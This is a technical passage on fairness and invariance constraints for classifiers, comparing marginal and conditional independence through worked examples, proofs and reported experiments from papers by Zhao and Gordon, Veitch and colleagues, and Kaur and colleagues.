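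The accuracy lost also depends on the stage at which a designer applies the constraint. Hardt and colleagues train the classifier without the constraint, then use the bias variable to adjust its output. In this example, the unconstrained rule's answers depend only on the fur, so the only adjusted rules that satisfy the conditional constraint are guesses, which score 50%. If the designer had kept the estimated probability of "dog" for each photograph, that probability and the fur together would reveal the shape, and the adjusted rule would reach 80%. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier under equalized odds can always be derived from the optimal probabilities. The constraint itself therefore lowers accuracy by ten points, and applying it to yes-or-no answers lowers it by another 30.

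### A lower bound on the errors of the two groups

The marginal rule's low score reflects a general limit. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if predictions are independent of B, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label, here the share of dogs.

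The proof has two steps. Let π₁ and π₀ be the base rates of the light and dark groups, e₁ and e₀ their error rates, and r the share of each group that the classifier classifies as "dog". The marginal constraint makes r the same for both groups.

1. Within a group, the share of "dog" answers can differ from the share of dogs only through errors, so |r − π₁| ≤ e₁ and |r − π₀| ≤ e₀.
2. The distance from π₁ to π₀ is at most the distance from π₁ to r plus the distance from r to π₀, so |π₁ − π₀| ≤ e₁ + e₀.

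This argument holds for any network, any amount of data and any cause of the link. In the example, the base rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 0.4 and the accuracy is at most 0.6. The marginal rule has an accuracy of 0.573, and its error rates add up to 0.854. That sum is slightly above the bound because shape doesn't always identify the animal. If it did, the best marginal rule would have an accuracy of exactly 0.6.

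The shape rule is wrong for 20% of each group, so its error rates sum to only 0.4. This sum can fall below the bound because the rule's output is allowed to depend on fur through the label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, by Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), shows that the lower bound falls to zero when the representation satisfies the conditional constraint. The paper adds that this is necessary for low error in both groups but does not guarantee it.

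The bound weights both groups equally, so most of the errors can fall in a small group without reducing overall accuracy much. Suppose only 5% of the animals had dark fur, the base rates stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, and shape identified every animal. A classifier could then be right about every light-furred animal and call 90% of the dark-furred ones dogs. It would satisfy the marginal constraint with an overall error of 4%, but be wrong about 80% of the dark-furred animals.

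If some dependence remains, the bound weakens to |π₁ − π₀| minus the remaining gap. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The label is an income of at least $50,000, and B is gender. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. The researchers trained an adversary to predict gender from the last hidden layer and varied the adversary's weight.

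| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The errors rise as the gap shrinks, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but the bound does not explain the size of the increase. The base rates differ by 0.197, and the unconstrained network's error rates already add up to 0.275, so the theorem would have allowed full independence with no increase in error. An adversary weight of 5 cut the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and added less than one point of overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. The stronger adversary may have removed information from the representation that had little effect on the gap, or it may have made training worse.

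### Can a constraint remove something and lose nothing?

Zhao and Gordon's bound concerns a difference in base rates. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) aim to cover other sources of bias too. They conclude that a marginally constrained representation cannot be both effective and harmless when training and deployment data have the same distribution, and they call this a futility result.

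They split the input into the signal S and the features that the bias variable produces, written X_B here. In the example X_B is the visible fur. A dataset counts as unbiased if X_B gives no further information about the label once S is known, that is, if Y ⊥ X_B | S. Their two requirements use mutual information:

- A constrained representation is effective if it contains no information about B in training, while the unconstrained representation would contain some: I(B; R_unconstrained) > I(B; R_constrained) = 0.
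- It is harmless if it contains as much information about the label at deployment as the whole input does: I(Y; R_constrained) = I(Y; S, X_B).

The argument then runs through four lemmas.

1. If R is independent of B in training, R is a function of S alone.
2. The unconstrained representation is independent of B if and only if the training data are unbiased.
3. Effectiveness therefore implies that the training data are biased. In unbiased data the unconstrained representation would contain nothing about B to remove.
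4. Harmlessness implies that the deployment data are unbiased. The information in the input splits into I(Y; S) + I(Y; X_B | S). By the first lemma, R contains at most I(Y; S), so the second term must be zero.

If both datasets have the same distribution, it would have to be biased and unbiased at once, which is a contradiction.

The second lemma assumes that the unconstrained network is ideally trained, meaning that it uses every feature that helps to predict the label and no others. Jones and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail when a network underfits or has too little data. The constraint might then act as a regulariser and improve accuracy even if the distribution does not change.

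The proofs in their appendix also take two steps that do not hold in general. For the first lemma, they argue that since X_B depends on B, a representation independent of B cannot use X_B. But a representation can use X_B in a way that cancels the dependence. In the worked example, the feature "shape and fur agree" uses both readings and is true for 74% of the light-furred animals and 74% of the dark-furred ones, so it is independent of fur even though it is computed from fur. The toy example of Zhang and colleagues, where the constrained score subtracts B, has the same structure.

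The proof of the second lemma assumes that a representation that uses only S is independent of B. This assumption is false when S determines the label exactly and the label is linked to B. The data then count as unbiased, because fur adds no information about the label once the shape is known, and the unconstrained network uses only shape. Its representation still contains information about fur, because most animals with a dog-like shape have light fur. A marginal constraint would remove that information, so it would be effective on unbiased data, which contradicts the third lemma.

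The conclusion still holds for persistent links, and a shorter argument shows why. Suppose a representation R loses no information about the label. The probability of "dog" given the whole photograph can then be computed from R. If R is independent of fur, the average of this probability is the same for light and dark animals. When the photograph shows the fur, that average is the share of dogs in each group, so the two shares must be equal and there is no link. So if the link remains at deployment and R is independent of B there, R has lost information about the label. This argument also covers the noiseless case and does not require R to be a function of S. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, by Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), describes the same conflict in terms of mutual information.

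A constraint can remove information from a classifier without making it less accurate. If dogs were so rare that "cat" was the best answer for every photograph, the best rule would always answer "cat" and would satisfy both constraints without any loss of accuracy. The classifier would lose only its ability to identify which animals are more likely to be dogs.

Many benchmarks for debiasing methods split one dataset at random into training and test images, so any link in the training set is also in the test set. With enough data, no constraint can raise average accuracy on such a test, because the unconstrained classifier is by definition the most accurate one for that distribution. Jones and colleagues found results consistent with this on medical images, where constrained networks at best matched unconstrained ones on data of the same kind as the training data.

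### Whether the signal settles the label

Some researchers say the conditional constraint doesn't reduce accuracy, and others say it does. Both can be right, because the loss depends on how fully the signal determines the label. The table varies the reliability of shape in the worked example and keeps fur at 0.9 in both training and deployment.

| How often shape matches the label | Unconstrained | Conditional constraint | Marginal constraint |
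|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 80% | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.573 |
| 95% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.594 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

In the last row, the signal determines the label exactly. The best classifier makes no errors and satisfies the conditional constraint, so that constraint doesn't reduce accuracy even though the link persists. The marginal constraint lowers accuracy by 40 points in the same row, and Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that it lowers accuracy for any link, however weak. Hardt and colleagues used this contrast in 2016 to argue for equalized odds over demographic parity. The theorem of Reimers and colleagues also concerns this case, since their model assumes that the signal determines the label.

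When shape is a less reliable signal, fur can supply information that shape lacks, but the conditional constraint prevents the classifier from using it. If shape is 80% reliable, the constraint lowers accuracy by ten points. At 95%, it doesn't lower accuracy, because shape is then more reliable than fur and the unconstrained classifier follows shape too. Even then, an animal with a dog-like shape is more likely to be a dog if its fur is light than if it is dark, and the constrained classifier can't assign different probabilities to the two cases.

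In the first row, shape does not help predict the label, so a classifier that meets the conditional constraint can only guess. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves a related result for equal opportunity, which applies the conditional constraint only to cases with the positive label. For certain noisy data sources, no predictor can satisfy equal opportunity and achieve non-trivial accuracy.

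A designer therefore needs to know how close the task is to the last row. Telling cats from dogs in clear photographs is close to it, because the picture nearly always shows which animal it is. Predicting absence from work, which Reimers and colleagues mention, is far from it, because nothing an employer knows in advance determines who will be absent. In a task like that, a conditional constraint will usually reduce accuracy if the link persists, and the designer has to decide whether ignoring the bias variable is worth the lost accuracy.

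### The extra cost when data are limited

The figures so far are for a classifier built from the exact probabilities. With limited data, a classifier that relies on a spurious feature can have lower error on data like the training data, even if the feature adds no information about the label once the signal is known.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a result of this kind for linear regression. In their model, the label depends only on the core features, which correspond to S, plus noise. The spurious features, which correspond to B, are correlated with the core features but do not themselves affect the label. The regression includes a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the loss.

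To measure reliance on the spurious features, they combine the spurious part of one example with the core part of another, such as by placing a truck on the blue background from an image of a boat. They then compute the covariance C between the model's output on the composite and the label of the example that supplied the background. If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

Without the ridge penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise if the data determine the weights uniquely. A small penalty lowers the test loss because it makes the weights less sensitive to noise in the training labels. It also shifts some weight to the spurious features, since spreading weight over correlated features gives a smaller sum of squared weights than concentrating it on one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. The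 proof requires enough examples per feature and core features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In this model, tuning the penalty for accuracy on data like the training data therefore leads to some reliance on the spurious features.

If the link then disappears, that reliance causes errors. For outputs and labels with mean 0 and variance 1, they show that the squared error on data without the link is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This is about 0.04 for C = 0.2 and 0.4 for C = 0.6, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting the mean.

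The theorem compares penalty strengths for a model that has access to both kinds of features. It does not show that a model without the spurious features would do worse. Khani and Liang (2020) make that comparison in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for noiseless linear regression with fewer examples than features. In their setting, the core features determine the label exactly, so the removed feature adds no information about it.

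One of their examples has two core features, z₁ and z₂. The label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is z₁ + αz₂, for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its label is 2 and its spurious feature is 1. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent tends to find in linear models.

- Without the spurious feature, the model learns the prediction 2z₁ and ignores z₂, about which it has seen nothing.
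- With it, the model gives a weight of 1 to z₁ and a weight of 1 to the spurious feature. Its prediction is therefore z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The correct weight on z₂ is 2. The model with the spurious feature comes closer to this weight than the model without it when α is between 0 and 4, and matches it at α = 2. For other values of α, removing the feature reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. In general, removal increases the error when the spurious feature's relationship to the label is similar in the directions that the training data cover and the directions that they miss. The training data alone cannot show whether this is so. Khani and Liang prove that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the dataset is balanced, meaning that the spurious feature and the label are independent.

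They also trained neural networks to recognise lipstick in CelebA portraits, where the spurious feature was earrings, and to detect toxicity in online comments, where the spurious features were words for social identities. Removing the spurious features lowered average accuracy and affected some groups much more than others. The networks that kept the features lost substantial accuracy when the researchers changed them at test time.

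Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with robust self-training, in which a model learns from the original labels and from its own labels for unlabelled examples. The resulting model did not use the spurious feature, but its average accuracy was similar to that of the model that did. More data can therefore reduce this part of the loss, but not the ten points lost in the worked example, where the missing information is only in the fur.

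## Why does the right constraint depend on how the bias variable and the label came to be linked?

In the example with shape and fur, the conditional constraint left the classifier using only shape, and the marginal constraint made it use fur. Both results assume that shape and fur are independent among animals with the same label. That is plausible because an animal's species determines its shape. In other tasks the features determine the label instead, and then the marginal constraint can be the right one. To choose between the constraints, a designer needs to know how the data came about, which a causal graph can describe.

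### How to read independence off a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables are independent if every path between them is closed. A path may run along the arrows or against them, and the variables in the middle determine whether it is open:

- In a chain (A → M → C) or a fork (A ← M → C), the path is open. Conditioning on M, which means comparing only cases with the same value of M, closes it.
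- In a collider (A → M ← C), the path is closed. Conditioning on M, or on an effect of M, opens it.

The rule for colliders is less intuitive. Suppose pneumonia and broken legs are unrelated in the population, and a hospital admits people only if they have at least one of the two. A patient without a broken leg must have pneumonia, so the two conditions are linked among the patients.

### Three sources of a link

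The first source of the link is a common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of product reviews. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers also mark more reviews as helpful, then positive reviews get more helpful votes even if readers do not care about tone.

Selection can also link the bias variable and the label. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the dataset will then have higher ratings than romantic comedies, even if genre and quality are unrelated among all films. Selecting films by review count conditions on a collider, because genre and quality both affect whether a film is included.

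Finally, one of B and Y may affect the other, often through features of the input. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. This kind of link usually persists as long as people behave the same way, whereas a link from a common cause or from selection can change with the mix of products or the rule for including films.

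### Counterfactual invariance

Engineers often check a classifier by changing a part of the input that should not matter. Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", for instance, should not change the predicted sentiment of a review. Veitch and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let X(b) be the input as it would have been if the bias variable had taken the value b and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if

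f(X(b)) = f(X(b′)) for all values b and b′,

except on inputs that have probability zero. The marginal and conditional constraints concern the distribution of outputs in groups, but this condition concerns every single case.

To find out what an invariant classifier can use, they split the input into three parts:

- The signal, S, is the part that B does not influence.
- The pure bias features, X_B, are the part that B influences and that has no causal connection to the label.
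- The entangled features, X_E, have a causal connection to both B and the label.

An invariant classifier can use only S. It has to ignore the entangled features as well as the pure bias features, because both would change if B changed.

The arrows between these parts and the label depend on the task. Predicting from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful is a causal task, because the text causes the votes. Here B is the sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Predicting a film's star rating from a review's text is an anti-causal task, because the reviewer's opinion causes the text. Here B is the genre, and replacing the comedian Adam Sandler with the romantic lead Hugh Grant in the text should not change the prediction. Sandler's name would be an entangled feature if his comedies were good but his films in other genres were bad.

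### Which constraint follows from which graph

Nobody can observe how a review would have read with a different sentiment, so training cannot normally impose invariance directly. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives the independence that every invariant classifier must satisfy in ordinary data:

| Task | Source of the link | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | common cause, selection or both | conditional |
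| Causal | common cause, no selection | marginal |
| Causal | selection, no common cause, purely spurious link | conditional |

The proof consists of reading paths between S and B off each graph, since an invariant classifier is a function of S.

1. In an anti-causal task, the label influences S and X_E, and B influences X_E and X_B. One path runs from S back to Y and then through the common cause or the selection to B. It is open, and conditioning on Y closes it. The other path, S ← Y → X_E ← B, is closed at the collider X_E. Therefore S ⊥ B | Y.
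2. In a causal task with a common cause U, the paths are S → Y ← U → B and S → Y ← X_E ← B. Both are closed because Y is a collider, so S ⊥ B. Conditioning on Y would open them.
3. In a causal task with selection, the dataset conditions on an effect of both Y and B, which opens the path S → Y → selection ← B. Conditioning on Y closes this path but would open the one through X_E. The result therefore requires that the link be purely spurious, which Veitch and colleagues define as Y ⊥ X | S, B. Once S and B are known, the rest of the input then gives no further information about the label.

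If a causal task has both a common cause and selection, neither constraint follows. More generally, no fixed constraint suits every causal graph.

A small example shows what happens in the second row of the table. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their tone, and the share that readers find helpful depends on both detail and tone, because positive reviews are more often about books:

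| Review | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 50% |
| Brief | 50% | 10% |

A classifier that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews satisfies the marginal constraint, since it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. It violates the conditional constraint because, among the helpful reviews, 0.9/1.4 = 64% of the positive ones are detailed, compared with 0.5/0.6 = 83% of the negative ones. A helpful negative review is less likely to have received its votes for being about a book, so it is more likely to have received them for its detail.

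A rule that ignores tone can satisfy the conditional constraint here only if it also ignores detail. The constraint makes the classifier use tone. The most accurate rule that satisfies it predicts "helpful" for every detailed positive review, 84% of the detailed negative ones, 16% of the brief positive ones and none of the brief negative ones.

This matters for proposals to use the conditional constraint in every case. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) adopts it without assuming a causal model, on the grounds that if Y and B are related, any good predictor of Y probably carries information about B. The review example is an exception, because detail predicts the label but carries no information about tone.

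The direction of the task alone does not determine which constraint is right. In the bias model of Reimers and colleagues, the signal S determines the label Y, yet their theorem favours the conditional constraint. Their result differs because S also influences B in the training data, so S and B are dependent without any path through Y. Veitch and colleagues leave out such connections in causal tasks. They name this as their main limitation and warn that their procedure discards too much information if S and B share a cause.

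Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the correspondence to a third criterion, calibration, which requires Y ⊥ B | f(X). This means that among cases with the same score, the label is equally common in every group. Counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute such as race. They match it with demographic parity when the data contain measurement error, with equalized odds when selection depends on the label, and with calibration when selection depends on the predictors.

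### Can a classifier satisfy the constraint without being invariant?

The converse of Theorem 3.2 is false, because a classifier can satisfy both constraints and still depend on fur color. Suppose half of the animals in each group, defined by species and fur color, face left and the other half face right. A classifier answers "dog" for light animals that face left and dark animals that face right, and "cat" for the rest. It answers "dog" for half of the animals in every group, so it satisfies both constraints exactly. Yet changing any animal's fur color would reverse the answer.

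Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this problem is general. No set of independences puts any lower limit on the probability that a yes-or-no classifier keeps its answer when B changes. The task loss pushes training away from useless classifiers like the one in the example. But a network could classify clear photographs by shape and apply the left-right rule only to blurred ones, without losing accuracy, because it would have to guess on those anyway.

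Fawkes and Evans also show that if all variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models the only exactly invariant functions are those that use no variable influenced by B. If B influences every variable, only a constant classifier is invariant. Images can be an exception. Fur colour affects most of the pixels in an animal's picture, but so regularly that a network can still recover the shape. "Almost all" excludes models with that much regularity because they have probability zero if one draws the model's probabilities at random.

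For anti-causal tasks, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) prove in *DISCO* that the conditional constraint is sufficient for a weaker property called causal stability. They split the difference between a classifier's outputs for two labels into three parts, which come from the label's stable effect on the input, the label's effect through unwanted intermediate variables, and common causes and selection. A classifier is causally stable if the last two parts are zero.

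The theorem covers all three sources of a link, including cases where the label influences the bias variable B and B influences the input. It assumes the designer has recorded all the bias variables. In practice, every value of B must also occur with every label.

This widens the case for the conditional constraint but does not contradict Fawkes and Evans. Causal stability concerns average outputs in groups of cases, and the left-right classifier satisfies it. Kavak and colleagues also tested individual cases, using computer-drawn shapes that they could move without changing anything else. The network had to tell large shapes from small ones, with horizontal and vertical position as bias variables. Without constraints, it was highly sensitive to both positions. Penalising both nearly removed this sensitivity, while penalising only one reduced sensitivity to both but did not eliminate it.

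### What holds when the link changes strength

Veitch and colleagues call two populations causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same share of each label, and differ only in the common cause or in the selection. For example, books might be rare in training and common at deployment. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier in every compatible population. The theorem covers squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

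In the anti-causal case, the proof takes one line. The best invariant classifier outputs the probability of each label given the signal, which is

P(Y | S) = P(S | Y) · P(Y) / Σ_y P(S | Y = y) · P(Y = y).

The share of each label and the way the label appears in the signal are the same across compatible populations. Together they determine the joint distribution of S and Y, so this probability and the classifier's expected loss also stay the same.

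Causal tasks need more assumptions. The link must be purely spurious, and if it comes from a common cause, the effects of that cause and of the signal on the label must be additive. Suppose instead that book buyers like detailed reviews and clothes buyers prefer brief ones. A change in the share of books could then reverse the relation between detail and helpfulness, and no classifier could learn this from the old mix. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a predictor built on the observed causes of the label can stop being invariant when their relation to unobserved causes shifts.

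For anti-causal tasks, Makar and D'Amour reach a similar guarantee without counterfactuals. They prove that the conditional constraint makes a classifier risk-invariant. They also identify the best risk-invariant predictor, assuming that the signal S is sufficient, which means that the label affects the input only through S and that S can be computed from the input.

1. In the population where B and Y are independent, the best predictor from the whole input is E[Y | S], because the other features add nothing.
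2. The expected loss of E[Y | S] is the same in every compatible population.
3. Any other risk-invariant predictor also has the same loss everywhere, so to beat E[Y | S] anywhere it would have to beat it in the population of step 1, which is impossible.

Since S ⊥ B | Y, this best predictor satisfies the conditional constraint. A designer who wants the lowest error that does not vary with the link can therefore impose the constraint without increasing that error, although the classifier will usually be less accurate than an unconstrained one on data like the training data.

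Makar and D'Amour consider sufficiency plausible for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where B is the patient's sex, because pneumonia looks much the same in men and women. It is less plausible for detecting heart conditions in electrocardiograms when B is age, since the same condition looks very different in children and adults.

### What an invariant classifier throws away

An entangled feature can be useful at every strength of the link. Suppose B is sex, half of the patients have a disease, and the disease leaves a mark on X-rays only in men. Healthy patients never have the mark. If the mark is the only relevant feature, an invariant classifier must ignore it, because an ill man would have no mark if he were a woman. The classifier can then only give every patient a 50% probability of disease.

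Another classifier could give a probability of illness of 100% when the mark is present and 50% when it is absent. It does better than the invariant classifier wherever there are ill men, and never does worse. The yes-or-no rule "ill if the mark is present" has an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 · P(male | ill), which is at least 50% and reaches 75% if half of the ill patients are men. The conditional constraint excludes this rule too, because its prediction for ill patients depends entirely on their sex.

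Veitch and colleagues use the same structure, with the input equal to "Y and B", to prove the first half of their Theorem 4.4, that the best invariant classifier is not generally the one with the lowest loss in its worst compatible population. In the second half, they prove that it is under the conditions of Theorem 4.2, provided the link is purely spurious and no value of B fixes the label. Under these conditions, any classifier that gains by using B when the link points one way loses when it points the other way, as the rule that follows fur did in the earlier example.

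Even when the link is purely spurious, the invariant classifier is best only in the worst case, which may not matter to a designer who expects the link to persist. Invariance is harder to justify when features are entangled, because the classifier gives up information that would have helped in every compatible population. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews and readers find length helpful, a classifier that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore length, even though length is a real reason readers vote a review helpful.

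Whether the classifier should ignore length is a judgement about the task. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which dependences are spurious, and note that using genre to predict a film's rating may or may not be reasonable. Kavak and colleagues let the designer leave useful intermediate variables out of the penalty. This recovers some of the lost information, but the designer has to know which variables are useful.

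### Experiments with text

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with a marginal or a conditional MMD penalty of varying strength. In the first experiment, the label was whether an Amazon review of clothing, shoes or jewellery gave four or five stars. They set B for each review by a coin toss and used it to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that B matched the label only 30% of the time. This task is anti-causal, since people write the text to explain their rating.

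The researchers had added the suffixes themselves, so they could swap them and count how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced these changes to 1.4% of predictions, while the best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the model insensitive to the suffix, but accuracy was then very low.

The second experiment used the natural wording of the reviews for both tasks, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, B. In the anti-causal task, the label was whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which affects what people write. In the causal task, the label was whether the review had received enough helpful votes. In training, a positive label went with positive sentiment in only 30% of cases. To test sensitivity, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

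In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swapped adjectives. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, much as the marginal constraint made the classifier use fur in the earlier example.

The researchers then varied the link between the bias variable and the label at test time. The unconstrained models' accuracy fell steeply as the link moved away from its training value. On the causal task, their accuracy was below chance when sentiment matched the label 80% of the time. Models with a small value of the matching penalty lost less accuracy as the link changed, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

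The causal task differs slightly from the case the theorem describes. The researchers created the link by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so sentiment affected the label directly rather than through a common cause. The marginal constraint is still the right one, because the path S → Y ← B is closed at Y. But the experiment does not test a link that comes from a natural common cause.

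The last dataset, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation such as "not", so B is the presence of a negation word. The task is anti-causal because the writers were given the label before they wrote the sentences. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, defined by label and negation, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty gave no improvement over unconstrained training.

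Kavak and colleagues repeated this test with a smaller language model, and the same kind of penalty helped much less. Conditional MMD raised accuracy on the worst group only from 61.6% to 62.7%. With their own penalty, which enforces the same constraint through conditional distance correlation, accuracy reached 76.0%. The conditional method of Pogodin and colleagues scored only 51.6%, although on Waterbirds it had the highest accuracy of all the debiasing methods, at 89.4%. As with the crosses and squares, methods that aim for the same independence can give very different results.

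## Can one constraint handle every kind of bias?

A dataset can contain several bias variables, each linked to the label in a different way. Veitch and colleagues derived the right constraint for one bias variable at a time. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) extended this to several at once in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They proved that no fixed constraint is right for every kind of link and built a training method that chooses a constraint for each variable.

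### Four kinds of bias variable

Their main results concern causal tasks, where the signal S causes the label, and S and the bias variables together produce the input. They distinguish four kinds of bias variable. In the table, "holds" means that the signal satisfies the independence condition, so a classifier that uses only the signal satisfies it too.

| How B relates to the label | Example | Marginal constraint | Conditional constraint |
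|---|---|---|---|
| No link | the hospital that prepared a tissue slide, when the task is to find tumours | holds | holds |
| The label causes B | the background in Waterbirds, which the dataset's makers chose to match the bird | fails | holds |
| A common cause links them | mentions of a demographic group in online comments, when the task is to detect toxicity | holds | fails |
| Selection links them | a film's genre, when a dataset includes only films with many reviews | fails | holds |

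Only the third row creates the conflict, so a designer who could rule out common causes could use the conditional constraint for the other three kinds of bias.

Data often come from several sources (called domains), such as different hospitals. If the signal is distributed differently across domains, these independences hold only within each domain, so a penalty has to compare cases from the same domain.

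### What the theorem excludes

No single independence between the signal, the bias variables and the label holds for all four kinds of bias (Theorem 3.1). Any method that trains with one fixed constraint will therefore fail to give a risk-invariant predictor on some dataset, even with only one bias variable (Corollary 3.2).

The proof relies on an earlier theorem in the paper. Suppose that P(B | Y) can change between populations while P(Y | S) stays the same. A risk-invariant predictor must then satisfy every independence that the signal satisfies. The rest takes three steps:

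1. Fix any constraint, such as the marginal one.
2. Choose a kind of link for which the signal violates it, such as a bias variable that the label causes.
3. The signal then satisfies a different independence, here the conditional one. A risk-invariant predictor must satisfy that one too, and the fixed constraint does not enforce it.

Taken literally, the result is too strong. A classifier that gives every case the same answer satisfies every constraint, and its error is the same in all these populations because the share of each label does not change. Equal error is also a weaker condition than independence, since two groups can have the same average loss with different score distributions. But the argument does show that for any fixed constraint, there are datasets where it excludes the classifier that uses only the signal. In the earlier examples, the marginal constraint excluded the rule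 that classifies by shape, and the conditional constraint excluded the rule that predicts helpful votes from detail.

Imposing both constraints at once does not help, because a binary classifier can satisfy both only if the bias variable and the label are not linked or the classifier is useless.

Despite the theorem, a designer can still choose the constraint from knowledge of how the data arose, as Kaur and colleagues recommend, or use a fixed constraint within a narrower family of tasks. For example, their appendix reverses the arrow between signal and label, which makes the task anti-causal, and the conditional constraint then holds for all four kinds. The theorem also does not apply to methods that impose no independence constraint, such as those that change the training data.

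The theorem also doesn't measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy when the link persists unchanged. It concerns populations in which P(B | Y) varies, and a classifier fails its criterion if the classifier's error varies too. If P(B | Y) stays as it was in training, that variation never occurs. In the worked example with shape and fur, the fur rule is not risk-invariant, but it beats the shape rule by ten points as long as the link stays at full strength.

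### Choosing the constraint for each variable

Kaur and colleagues call their method Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization. The user states which of the four kinds each bias variable belongs to, and the method looks up an independence that the signal satisfies for that kind. It then adds an MMD penalty for each variable to the training loss. If the data don't fit the four kinds, the user can supply a full causal graph, and the method finds the independences from its paths.

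They compared it with unconstrained training and 14 other methods on three sets of images:

- **Coloured and rotated digits.** The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The digits are rotated by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test.
- **Small NORB.** These are pictures of toys in five categories. Lighting follows the category closely in training but not in the test, and the camera angle varies independently of the category.
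- **Waterbirds.** The background matches the bird in 95% of training images. In a harder version, the researchers also added darkness to half of the training images and rain to all the test images.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the test domain. For Waterbirds, it is accuracy on the worst group defined by bird and background.

| Bias variables | No debiasing | Best of the 14 other methods | Adaptive method |
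|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| NORB: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| NORB: camera angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| NORB: both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds: background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

On the colour task, the best possible score is 75%, because the dataset's makers mislabelled a quarter of the digits. The adaptive method scores within five points of that. On the combined task, it scores only four points above guessing, so choosing the right constraint for each variable did not solve it. When the bias variable has no link to the label, as with rotation and camera angle, the adaptive method does not clearly outperform the others.

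The adaptive method's large leads on colour and lighting overstate how much the choice of constraint helps. In those tests, all the methods received the images and their domains, but only the adaptive method also received each image's colour or lighting. On Waterbirds with background alone, all the methods had the same information, and the adaptive method led by six points.

Even there, the results do not follow the theory closely. The label determines the background, so the conditional constraint should be the right one, but an adversary that enforced the marginal constraint scored 78.5% and one that enforced the conditional constraint scored 69.9%. The adaptive method scored 84.5%, while an existing conditional MMD method that targets the same independence scored 77.0%. The way a method enforces a constraint can therefore matter as much as which constraint it enforces.

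### The same penalty with four constraints

A cleaner comparison uses one kind of penalty and changes only what it conditions on. Kaur and colleagues ran it on the lighting task:

| Constraint on the representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each domain | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting within each category | 79.7% |
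| Independent of lighting within each category and domain | 85.4% |

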